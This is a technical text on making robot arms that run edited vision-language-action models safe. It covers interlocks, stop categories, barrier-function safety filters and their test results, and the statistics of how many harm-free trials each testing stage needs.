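*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the best-known case of software replacing hardware interlocks. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, moved more of this work to software and left out some of the hardware.

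One software error appeared when an operator changed the type or energy of the beam during the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. Part of the program did not register the change, so the machine could end up with some settings for one treatment and some for another. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had excluded programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$, without justification.

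The Therac-20 contained the same error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week when new students practised on it, then stopped tripping for months. After the Therac-25 accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced the trips to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the error had only been a nuisance.

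The Therac-20's safety record was therefore no evidence that its software would be safe without the interlocks. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, not of the software itself. Likewise, if a robot running an edited model has hurt nobody behind a light curtain, the curtain may be the reason.

AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. But in *The Therac-25*, an article written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. On a robot, a tester can check for this by tracing the emergency-stop circuit from the button to the motors. If the circuit passes through the computer that runs the model, a crash of that computer could disable the button.

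### From the motor outward

The innermost layer is a circuit in the motor drive, usually called safe torque off, that blocks the signals the drive needs to power the motor, so the model's commands no longer have any effect. Most arms also have spring-loaded brakes that close when they lose power.

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens | Effect on an arm carrying a full beaker |
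|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | The brakes stop the arm abruptly, and the liquid may spill |
| 1 | The drives slow the arm, then the motors lose power | A smoother stop that depends on the drives until the arm is still |
| 2 | The drives slow the arm and hold it still under power | The arm keeps its pose as long as the drives keep working |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. A category 2 stop is suitable for a pause, with a separate safety-rated monitor that cuts the power if the arm moves.

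The next layer is safety-rated limits on speed and position. An ordinary speed limit is a number in a program, and a fault in that program can defeat it. A safety-rated limit typically measures the motion through two channels and stops the arm if either reading is too high or the two disagree. These limits do not depend on what is on the table, so an arm moving at a permitted speed in a permitted space can still crush a hand.

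Other devices respond to people. An enabling switch has three positions, and the robot can move only while someone holds the switch in the middle one. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, because a startled person may do either. A light curtain stops the robot when someone breaks one of its beams. The separation formula from the constrained workspace determines how far from the robot to put the curtain. The beams cover only the boundary, so they may not detect someone already inside. The restart button should therefore be outside, where the operator can see the whole area.

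After any stop, the software should discard the movements remaining in the current batch. Otherwise the arm could restart with movements based on an old picture, perhaps towards someone who has just reached in.

### How reliable a stop has to be

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions, such as an emergency stop, by how often they may fail dangerously. It calls the grades performance levels.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
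|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | $3\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-6}$ | 38 to 110 years |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |

The required level depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the hazard. The standard classes injuries as slight if they are normally reversible and serious if they are not. In its usual decision chart, a risk of irreversible injury requires at least level c, or level e if people are also often exposed to the hazard and can hardly avoid it. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made level d the default for industrial robots, while the 2025 edition sets requirements for individual functions. These levels protect people, so a team with an irreplaceable sample must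 decide how reliable the sample's protection should be.

Testers could not show that an edited network meets level d by running it. To be 95% confident of fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, they would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 340 years on a single robot. Engineers can justify such figures for a relay circuit because it has few parts and they know how, and how often, each one fails, but they have no comparable knowledge of a network with 3 billion weights.

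A safety device can have a high performance level and still be set to the wrong limit. Even a light curtain rated at level e, the highest, may be too close to an arm that an edit has made faster.

### Humanoids and the law on machinery

Cutting the power is the usual last resort. A bench-mounted arm with working brakes then stays close to where it was, but a humanoid may fall over, which is itself a hazard. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. The draft had reached the committee stage by mid-2026. It covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, but not homes. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, describes a three-year timeline that began in July 2025, so the standard may not be ready until mid-2028.

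According to the trade site Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations*, only China has a complete national standard specific to humanoids. The site says that North American practice is to certify the application, while China certifies the robot's intelligence. If that is right, an internal edit changes what the Chinese certificate covers. In early tests of an edit, an overhead tether lets the team cut a humanoid's power without it falling.

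The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the 2006 directive, according to a note from the Northern Ireland Assembly. A European Parliament summary lists the products that need third-party assessment, including safety components that use machine learning to carry out safety functions and whose behaviour is fully or partially "self-evolving".

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. In *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, the testing company Intertek expects further rules under the Machinery Regulation to impose equivalent requirements.

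The new regulation also clarifies that an AI system fulfils a safety function under the AI Act only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. By that test, an edit that makes a robot arm faster has no safety function, but one sold as a way to keep the arm away from people's hands probably does. Manufacturers may therefore have a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to use a conventional stop circuit for that protection instead.

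### A simple controller that takes over

A hardware interlock usually ends the task. Software between the model and the motors can correct a movement and let the task continue, though it is generally less reliable than an interlock.

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a capable controller that is hard to verify with a simple one that engineers can check thoroughly. A small decision program runs the capable controller until the machine approaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover, then switches to the simple one. On a robot arm, the edited VLA would be the capable controller and a braking routine could be the simple one.

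The switch has to come early enough for the arm to stop. Checking once per batch of movements would be too slow, so the decision program needs to run at its own faster rate. It also needs to use measurements that don't come from the VLA.

The simple fallback controller also has to suit the task. If a robot arm stops while pouring acid, the acid keeps flowing, so the controller should turn the bottle upright before stopping the arm.

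### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function corrects movements gradually. Engineers choose a quantity $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit, such as the gap between a carried mug and the shelf above it. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha_b h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. (The literature usually writes $\alpha$, which here already stands for steering strength.)

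If the mug rises at speed $u$, the gap shrinks at the same speed, so $\dot h = -u$ and the condition becomes

$$u \le \alpha_b h$$

With $\alpha_b = 10$ per second, the mug can rise at up to 1 m/s when the gap is 10 cm, at up to 0.2 m/s when it is 2 cm, and not at all when it is zero. If the model commands 0.25 m/s upward, the filter changes nothing until the gap is down to 2.5 cm, then slows the arm smoothly. The arm can always move down. In three dimensions, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the one the model issued.

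The guarantee depends on timing. If the arm holds each command for a time $\Delta t$, a mug moving at the speed limit ends the step with a gap of

$$h - \alpha_b h\,\Delta t = (1 - \alpha_b\,\Delta t)\,h$$

With $\alpha_b = 10$, this stays positive only if the arm holds each command for less than 0.1 seconds. At 20 commands a second, the gap shrinks by at most half with each command. But if the software filtered only the first command in a batch and the arm held that speed for 0.8 seconds, the mug could hit the shelf.

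The arm must also be able to brake at $\alpha_b u$ to follow the limit. With $\alpha_b = 10$, that is 10 m/s² at a speed of 1 m/s, and an arm that brakes at 2 m/s² can follow the limit only from 0.2 m/s or less. For the same arm to follow it from 0.25 m/s, $\alpha_b$ should be somewhat below 8 to allow for delays.

### Tests of barrier filters on robot models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a filter for $\pi_{0.5}$. At the start of each run, a vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to cause trouble. The software uses depth images to locate this obstacle and fits an ellipsoid around it. The filter keeps this ellipsoid apart from a second one around the gripper. The researchers proved that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if each ellipsoid fully encloses its object. Across 1,600 simulated runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision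 from 82.9% to 31.1%. The researchers attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the software misidentified, misplaced or made too small, and to parts of the arm that the filter did not cover.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, reran AEGIS on the same scenes and found a similar collision rate of 30.75%. Agarwal then extended the filter to cover the wrist and forearm and tracked the hazard as it moved. In a test with a small real arm, a person carried a bottle or box across the arm's path.

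In *EmbodiSteer*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on two real arms. Their robot model was not a VLA and had learned from a handheld gripper, so it had no information about the arm's shape. The method corrects the movements at each step as the model generates them.

| Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
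|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, simulated still obstacles | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Agarwal, simulated still and moving hazards | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| EmbodiSteer, two real arms | 58 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 25 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

The filters clearly prevent many collisions. Even Agarwal's small hardware result would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, if the runs were independent. However, the simulated collision rates include any movement of the hazard by more than 1 mm. When Agarwal counted only recorded contact between the robot and the hazard, the rate was 13.2% instead of 53.9%.

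Task success can rise when an arm avoids an obstacle, because the arm doesn't knock the obstacle into its path. But on the longest tasks in the AEGIS test, task success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

None of these rates is close to what ISO 13849 requires of a stop function. The filter's failures usually come from errors in the obstacle's estimated position, not from the inequality. When Agarwal moved a hazard by 5 cm without updating its ellipsoid, the filter kept only 27.6% of its benefit. In 6 of 624 runs, the vision-language model chose a wrong name and the filter protected a different object.

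Correcting movements during generation may work better than correcting them afterwards. Wang, Lv and colleagues compared the two in simulation on nine arms. Correction afterwards cut collisions from 57.6% to 17.9%, while correction during generation cut them to 11.5%, with higher task success. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) also builds the constraints into generation. Across eight settings in one group of tasks, 84% of runs with this method avoided collisions, compared with 75% for AEGIS.

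Their method was slower, averaging about 306 steps per run compared with 201. In four of the eight settings it averaged more than 300 steps, the time limit Hu and colleagues used for those tasks. It therefore probably had longer to finish, which makes the comparison of task success unreliable. Building a limit into generation also makes the limit more dependent on the model, so a separate check on the final command is still necessary.

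### Limiting a movement or changing a choice

The simulated lift test by Buurmeijer and colleagues compares interventions inside the model with limits outside it. The arm had to keep an object below 10 cm in one version and lift it above 20 cm in the other, with 100 rollouts per method. Clipping the commanded movement worked well in both versions. Shifting the activations also greatly increased compliance and kept task success high. Clamping neurons met the upper limit in about 74% of runs and the lower limit in none.

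Another method that works outside the model is to generate several batches of movements and choose one that meets the limit, or the one that comes closest if none does. With 100 candidates, fewer than 10% of runs complied with either limit, even though computing time rose by 583%. If the draws were independent and one good candidate were enough, each candidate would have had at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of complying, and sampling cannot select a movement that the model almost never generates.

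A geometric limit outside the model is simpler to check and applies whichever edit is running. It still holds after the next patch because the shelf is in the same place, even if the activations have changed.

An inner edit can make the arm pick up a banana instead of a fork, which a height limit cannot do. Inner edits can also influence behaviour that depends on other robots. Das and colleagues used their edits to keep real quadrotor drones in formation while the original network kept steering them towards goals and around obstacles.

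A separate camera program outside the model could also recognise the fork and prevent the gripper from closing on it. But the program can only block the fork, so an arm still directed towards the fork may hover over it until time runs out. A reasonable division is to use the edit to make the arm more likely to pick up the banana, and the outer limit to block the fork when the edit fails.

The camera program should not take its information from the edited network. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the VLA's own attention to find what the filter should avoid. This avoids the need for another detector, but an edit that changes the model's attention could also change what the filter avoids.

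The edit and the filter need testing together as well as separately. The tests above did not put an internally edited VLA behind a filter, but Agarwal tried something similar. To make $\pi_{0.5}$ faster, Agarwal removed unused input positions and halved the number of steps the model takes to refine its movements. In one set of moving-hazard scenes, these changes had no significant effect on success without the filter, but significantly reduced it, by 4.2 percentage points, with the filter on. The difference between the two effects might be chance, but testing the faster model only without the filter would have missed the loss.

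### When a barrier causes harm

A correction can push the robot into situations that were rare in its model's training data. Hu and colleagues found that when AEGIS lifted the arm over an obstacle, the arm avoided the collision but sometimes then moved erratically and never returned to its task. In Agarwal's tests with still obstacles, the share of runs that avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. An edit for carrying objects higher already moves the arm towards unfamiliar heights, and a filter that lifts it over a box would move it higher still.

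Wang, Lv and colleagues found that stronger corrections reduced collisions and raised success up to a point, but very strong ones lowered success. Training the model on a larger and more varied set of demonstrations helped it finish the task after a correction.

A feedback edit can work against the filter. If the filter holds the arm below a shelf while a PID controller is steering it upwards, the controller's error accumulates (windup) and increases the steering strength. The arm may then jump upwards once it is clear of the shelf. The software should stop adding to the accumulated error whenever an outside limit is active.

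Sometimes no command satisfies every constraint, for instance when a moving hazard has come too close. Agarwal's program then carries out the model's original command and logs the event. This is acceptable in an experiment with a bottle, but near a hand the default should be to stop, or to retreat in a tested way if stopping would trap the hand.

Learned filters can also be too restrictive. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives an example of a filter that kept a robot from spilling a bag's contents but also kept it from lifting the bag. This can happen when a filter is trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, because it then has little basis for comparing actions until a spill is close.

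Stopping the arm can itself cause harm. A vacuum gripper may drop its load when it loses power, while a spring-closed gripper will hold the load but also keep squeezing a trapped finger. Brakes can hold an arm against someone's body, so the team needs a way to move the joints without motor power and should practise using it. Even a short delay matters, since an object falls about 5 cm in the first tenth of a second. Before relying on a stop, the team should trigger it with a dummy load in each phase of the task, including lifting, pouring and handing over objects.

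### When a barrier hides a bad edit

The fuses on the Therac-20 protected patients but hid the software error for years, because people treated each blown fuse as an inconvenience. An interlock can hide a bad edit to a robot's model in the same way. The arm stops, someone presses reset, and the log records an interrupted run with no damage.

Each interlock stop should therefore count as a failure of the edit, as should a speed limit that takes effect during a trial, and be recorded at the level of harm that would probably have followed. If a light curtain stops the arm 20 cm from a person's hand, the report should record a possible level 4 event. Some stops will have causes unrelated to the edit, such as a visitor leaning through the beams while the arm is still. The tester can exclude those after checking the log, under a rule set before the trials begin.

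The same rule would be too strict for a filter that works continuously. Agarwal's filter corrected about a quarter of all steps, so counting every correction as a failure would reject any edit, and the unedited model too. It is more useful to compare how often the filter corrects the edited and unedited models in the same scenes. If it corrects 25% of the unedited model's steps and 40% of the edited model's, the edited model depends more on the filter, even if neither version hits anything. The size of the corrections also matters, because a few large ones near a hand are more worrying than many small ones beside a box.

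These comparisons require a log of both the original and the filtered commands. The tester can then replay the original commands in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without the barrier. A simulated collision is a reason to rework the edit, even though the real arm touched nothing.

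## How many trials each stage needs before the next

An edit that breaks nothing in 50 physical trials may still break something in one run out of 20. The number of harm-free trials a stage needs depends on how rare the harm has to be.

### What a clean record rules out

Let $p$ be the chance that a run ends in a particular kind of failure. If $p$ is the same in every run and no run affects another, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

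$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 50 clean runs this gives 5.8%. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, so the limit after $n$ clean runs is roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The 95% confidence level means that an edit that fails in more than 5.8% of runs would pass the 50-run test less than 5% of the time. Passing does not make it 95% likely that an edit's failure rate is below 5.8%, because that likelihood also depends on how reliable such edits usually are.

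The table turns the formula round and adds the time on one arm, assuming a one-minute run and a one-minute reset.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time on one arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 100,000 hours (11 years without a break) |

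At eight hours a day, the third row takes two and a half weeks and the fourth takes half a year. Badithela and colleagues note that most robotics studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 trials. Even 40 trials without a failure leave a possible failure rate of up to 7.2%.

A single failure makes the test longer. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trials if one of them fails and about 6,300 if two do. Before starting, the tester has to decide how many failures to allow. A tester who instead extends the test after each failure until the upper limit on the failure rate looks acceptable will approve bad edits more than 5% of the time.

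### Why physical trials cannot show very low rates

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

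Cars pose a less extreme version of the same problem. In the United States in 2013, road crashes killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. This is the rule of three again, since $3 / (1.09 \times 10^{-8}) \approx 275$ million.

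A bigger fleet would shorten the testing but only partly solve the problem. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, uses a harder target of 8.8 billion miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night 400 years to cover, or 100,000 cars driven an hour a day 14 years. Similarly, 100 caged arms could get through 3 million trials in six weeks. But they would need 3 million scenes that differ in the ways real kitchens do, and a fleet outside the cage would put at risk the people the test is meant to protect.

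Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the limit in a form that is easier to apply to a working robot. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance of getting through a further $t$ hours after $t_0$ clean ones is

$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A robot that has run for 100 hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another 100 without one. If it works 2,000 hours a year, its chance of getting through the next year without a failure is about 5%.

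Fixing each failure as it appears does not remove the need for many trials. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly 12 times as much testing made the software less than four times as reliable, because testing finds the common faults first and the rare ones take longer and longer to find. They also warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Adjusting the steering strength after a failure creates a new edit, so the count of clean trials restarts at zero.

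### Comparing each run with an unedited one

The methods below can reduce the number of trials, but each requires an extra assumption.

A paired comparison runs the edited and unedited models from the same starting scene. Scenes where both succeed or both fail tell the tester nothing about the difference between them, so only the others count. Suppose that in 100 scenes, both models succeed in 66 and both fail in 20. The edited model alone fails in 12, and the unedited model alone fails in 2. If the edit made no difference, those 14 disagreements would fall either way like coin tosses, and the chance of 12 or more going against the edit is

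$$\frac{\binom{14}{12}+\binom{14}{13}+\binom{14}{14}}{2^{14}} = \frac{106}{16{,}384} \approx 0.6\%$$

A tester who ignored the pairing would see success rates of 78% and 68%. A drop that large arises by chance about 6% of the time, so the tester would conclude that it was possibly due to chance.

The method assumes that someone can restore the scene exactly for the second run. It also measures only the difference between the edited and unedited models, so it can show no difference when both are dangerous. When harm is rare, the method doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, because the two runs in a pair almost never differ. Ruling out one extra injury per 1,000 runs still takes 2,995 pairs with no extra injury, or 5,990 runs.

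Correcting a simulator with paired trials, as described earlier, is another way to save hardware runs when the simulator tracks the robot well.

### Stopping early

With an ordinary statistical test, it is a mistake to check the results every few trials and stop once they seem clear, because each look adds another chance of a false alarm. If there are five evenly spaced looks, each with a 5% chance, the total chance is about 14%.

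*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a test that lets the tester check the results after each trial. The tester first fixes the acceptable false-alarm rate and a maximum number of trials. For every possible pair of success counts after each trial, the software then works out whether to stop or continue, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole plan stays within the limit.

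How much STEP reduces the number of trials depends on how far apart the models' success rates are. On a real two-armed robot that folded a towel, one model succeeded in 56% of runs and another in 92%. STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each model to tell them apart, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed, whereas the researchers had run 50. On a task of putting a carrot on a plate, where the differences were 8 and 9 percentage points, STEP still hadn't reached a decision after 100 trials of each model.

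An edit that lowers performance by 9 points could therefore go through 200 runs without a conclusive result. The pass condition should require evidence that the loss is below a set limit, so that an inconclusive test does not count as a pass.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to runs with partial credit. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running total of evidence $X$ that starts at 1. To test whether an edit does harm, let $r_u$ and $r_e$ be the scores of the unedited and edited models on the next trial, each between 0 and 1:

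$$X_{\text{new}} = \big(1 + \xi\,(r_u - r_e)\big)\,X_{\text{old}}$$

The number $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each trial affects $X$, and the software chooses it using only earlier trials. If the edit does no harm, $X$ does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as $X$ reaches 20. If $\xi = 0.5$ and the edited model scores 0.4 lower in every trial, each trial multiplies $X$ by 1.2, and $X$ passes 20 on the 17th trial.

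On five hardware tasks, N-SCORE with partial-credit scoring needed 286 runs in total, STEP with success-or-failure scoring needed 376, and a fixed plan used 500. The partial credit measured progress through the task, so a robot that completed nine of ten steps and then dropped the glass would score 0.9. A safety test therefore needs a score based on harm.

Both tests assume that trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. They are good at rejecting bad edits quickly, but when the harm is rare, they don't reduce the number of trials needed to pass a safe one. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without harm, however often the tester checks the results.

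Testing several steering strengths also raises the chance of a false result. Five strengths and the unedited model make 15 possible pairs, and dividing a 5% error rate equally among them leaves 0.33% for each. *AnyRank* (2026) describes a less wasteful method that moves the allowance for error between comparisons as the results come in. A simpler option is to compare each strength only with the unedited model, which leaves five comparisons at 1% each. The best-performing strength then needs fresh trials, because the best of five results is partly due to luck.

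### Near misses as an earlier signal

Interlock stops and narrow clearances are much more common than injuries, so they give evidence sooner. Suppose the edited arm triggers 12 stops in 600 runs, the unedited arm triggers 3 in the same scenes, and no scene stops both. If the edit made no difference, a split at least this bad for it would occur 1.8% of the time, by the coin-toss calculation above. This gives the tester grounds to reject the edit before anyone has been hurt.

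Estimating an injury rate from stops is much harder. If 1 stop in 50 would have become an injury without the interlock, then 12 stops in 600 runs imply one injury in 2,500 unprotected runs. Nobody has measured that share for edited robot models, and the edit can change it. A faster arm spends less time near people, so it may cause fewer near misses, but each may be more dangerous.

Self-driving companies keep a similar record of disengagements, the moments when control passes from the software to a human driver. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept that extrapolating the trend in disengagements is useful for planning but argue against basing safety claims on it. The same caution applies to interlock stops, whose number can fall because someone moved a light curtain. Some harm also occurs without any earlier near miss. An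 arm that closes its gripper at a remembered position may do so a thousand times without incident before someone's hand is there.

### Using what the team already believes

Bayesian methods combine the trials with earlier evidence. They normally require a full probability distribution over possible failure rates, and with no failures observed, the answer depends heavily on that choice. Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below some goal $\epsilon$. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. After $n$ clean trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than $p$ is at least

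$$C = \frac{(1-\epsilon)^n\,\theta}{(1-\epsilon)^n\,\theta + (1-p)^n\,(1-\theta)}$$

For a robot, take a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 runs and a claim of no more than 1 in 1,000.

| Belief before testing that the edit meets the goal | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The ordinary test needs 2,995 trials. A strong prior belief that the system meets the goal cuts that number by almost three-quarters, and a weak one nearly doubles it. In the driving example, Zhao and colleagues found that the 275 million miles fall to 69 million with a strong belief and rise to 476 million with a weak one. No number of trials without a failure can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about failure rates below it.

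A belief as strong as 90% seems hard to justify for a steering edit, because steering has often failed on changed inputs. Zhao and colleagues have in mind cars whose learned driving software is backed up by a simple safety system that engineers can verify in the usual way. On a robot, the strong belief would have to come from the interlock, so the claim would cover the arm and interlock together.

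A team might also want to count the unedited model's clean record as evidence for the edited one. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a change from version A to version B, with a stated confidence that B is no worse than A. In the driving example, version A has already driven the 69 million miles it needed.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
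| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt means repeating more than a quarter of the original testing. With 80% confidence, B needs more miles than A did, partly because the assessor has no separate belief that B meets the goal. More old evidence also has limited value. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) with 200 clean runs in a new setting, 1,000 clean runs from the old setting raised confidence only from 84% to 90%, and further old runs would have added little.

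### The same edit on two tasks

The acceptable failure rate depends on the consequences of a failure. Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, much as ISO 13849 does for machinery. The invented example below applies similar reasoning to an edit that makes a robot arm carry cups faster.

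On the first task, the arm moves plastic cups inside a fence. A dropped cup takes someone a minute to clear up, so the team accepts a drop in 1 run in 20. The edit passes after 59 runs without a drop. If the team allows one drop, it needs 93 runs. If it allows two, it needs 124, which take about four hours.

On the second task, the arm makes the same movements at a bench where a person sometimes reaches in. It does 50,000 runs a year, and the team wants less than one injury in 200 years, or 1 in 10 million runs. An injury needs three things to happen together:

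$$P(\text{injury}) = e \times h \times m$$

Here $e$ is the chance that a hand is in the way during a run, $h$ is the chance that the arm then moves into it, and $m$ is the chance that the interlock fails to stop that movement. Suppose a hand is in the way in 1 run in 50 and the interlock misses 1 dangerous movement in 1,000. The edit then has to satisfy

$$h \le \frac{10^{-7}}{0.02 \times 0.001} = 0.005$$

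With the interlock, the limit on $h$ is 1 in 200, and testing to that limit takes 598 clean trials with a dummy hand in the way, or about 20 hours. Without the interlock, the limit would be 1 in 200,000, and testing would take about 600,000 trials, or more than two years of continuous work.

The tester also needs evidence for the interlock's miss rate. Showing by trials alone that it is at most 1 in 1,000 takes another 2,995 stops without a miss, though engineers can support part of the claim with data on the components. If two limits each hold with 95% confidence, both hold with only 90% confidence. To keep 95% overall, the tester can set each at 97.5%, which raises the 598 trials to 736.

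### When the edit also weakens the interlock

The multiplication is valid only if $m$ is the miss rate for the movements that this edit causes. A figure from the interlock's ordinary tests may be far too low. Suppose engineers placed the light curtain for the unedited arm's speed. It catches 999 dangerous movements in 1,000 at that speed. When the edited arm moves into a hand, it is usually moving faster than the curtain's distance allows for, and the arm fails to stop in time once in 5. The injury rate is then

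$$0.02 \times 0.005 \times 0.2 = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

or one injury a year instead of one in 200 years. Each separate test gave a correct figure, but the edit caused both the hazard and the conditions in which the interlock fails.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal that failures are linked. Butler and Finelli consider separately written programs that check one another, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a thousand times higher, a hundred years of testing would still most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than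 they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A clear glass on a shiny bench might be hard both for the robot's model and for a camera meant to stop the arm.

The remedy is to measure $m$ under the edit. The tester can take the most dangerous movements that the edited model proposed in simulation or shadow mode, replay them on the arm with a dummy hand in place, and count how often the interlock stops them in time. Until then, the safe assumption is that the interlock gives no protection against this edit, which in the example means allowing for an injury in 1 run in 10,000.

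### Counting each situation separately

The same edit can have opposite effects on different inputs, so an average can improve while one situation gets much worse. In this invented test of 1,000 runs per model, the edit halves the overall collision rate.

| Situation | Runs per model | Collisions, unedited | Collisions, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reaches in from the left | 50 | 2 (4%) | 10 (20%) |
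| Everything else | 950 | 38 (4%) | 10 (1%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 20 (2%) |

At a bench where half of people's reaches come from the left, the edit would raise the collision rate from 4% to about 10%.

The same problem can go unnoticed in a clean record. If only 30 of 3,000 clean runs include a reach from the left, the overall limit is 0.1%, but the limit for that situation is 9.5%. The shadow log shows where the edit pushed the wrong way, so it is a good guide to which situations need their own count. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 clean runs in each situation. With ten situations, keeping 95% confidence in all the limits at once takes 528 clean runs in each.

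Repeating a scene can add less evidence than testing a new one. Suppose 30 layouts are each run 100 times, giving 3,000 clean runs. If the layout alone decides whether the arm fails, these count as only 30 trials, and the limit is again 9.5%. Otherwise, they count as between 30 and 3,000 trials, depending on how much the runs within a layout vary. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adapts conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be related in this way.

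These counts are possible only if the log records the situation and the kind of failure. Salako and Muhammad found that records that give only the number of failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. For a monitor that stops the arm, four errors in 50,000 decisions could be four unnecessary stops or four failures to stop for a person's hand.

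### Numbers for each stage

For the bench task above, a team could set the following minimums. They are based on the formula and the rates this team is willing to accept, so a team with a different task would need different minimums.

| Stage | What counts as one trial | Clean trials | What they rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline analysis | One recorded run, judged by its worst frame | 299 in each situation | A large push the wrong way in 1 run in 100 |
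| Simulation | One edited run with a matching unedited run | 2,995 in each situation | A serious simulated collision that only the edit causes, in 1 run in 1,000 |
| Shadow mode | One whole run | 299 in each situation | A dangerous proposal in 1 run in 100 |
| Constrained workspace | One run with a dummy hand in the way | 598 | Contact with the hand in 1 run in 200 |
| Behind interlocks | One run of ordinary work | 2,995 | A stop caused by the edit in 1 run in 1,000 |

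In shadow mode, each run counts as one trial because the decisions within a run are so alike. Eight hours may produce 36,000 decisions but only a few hundred runs.

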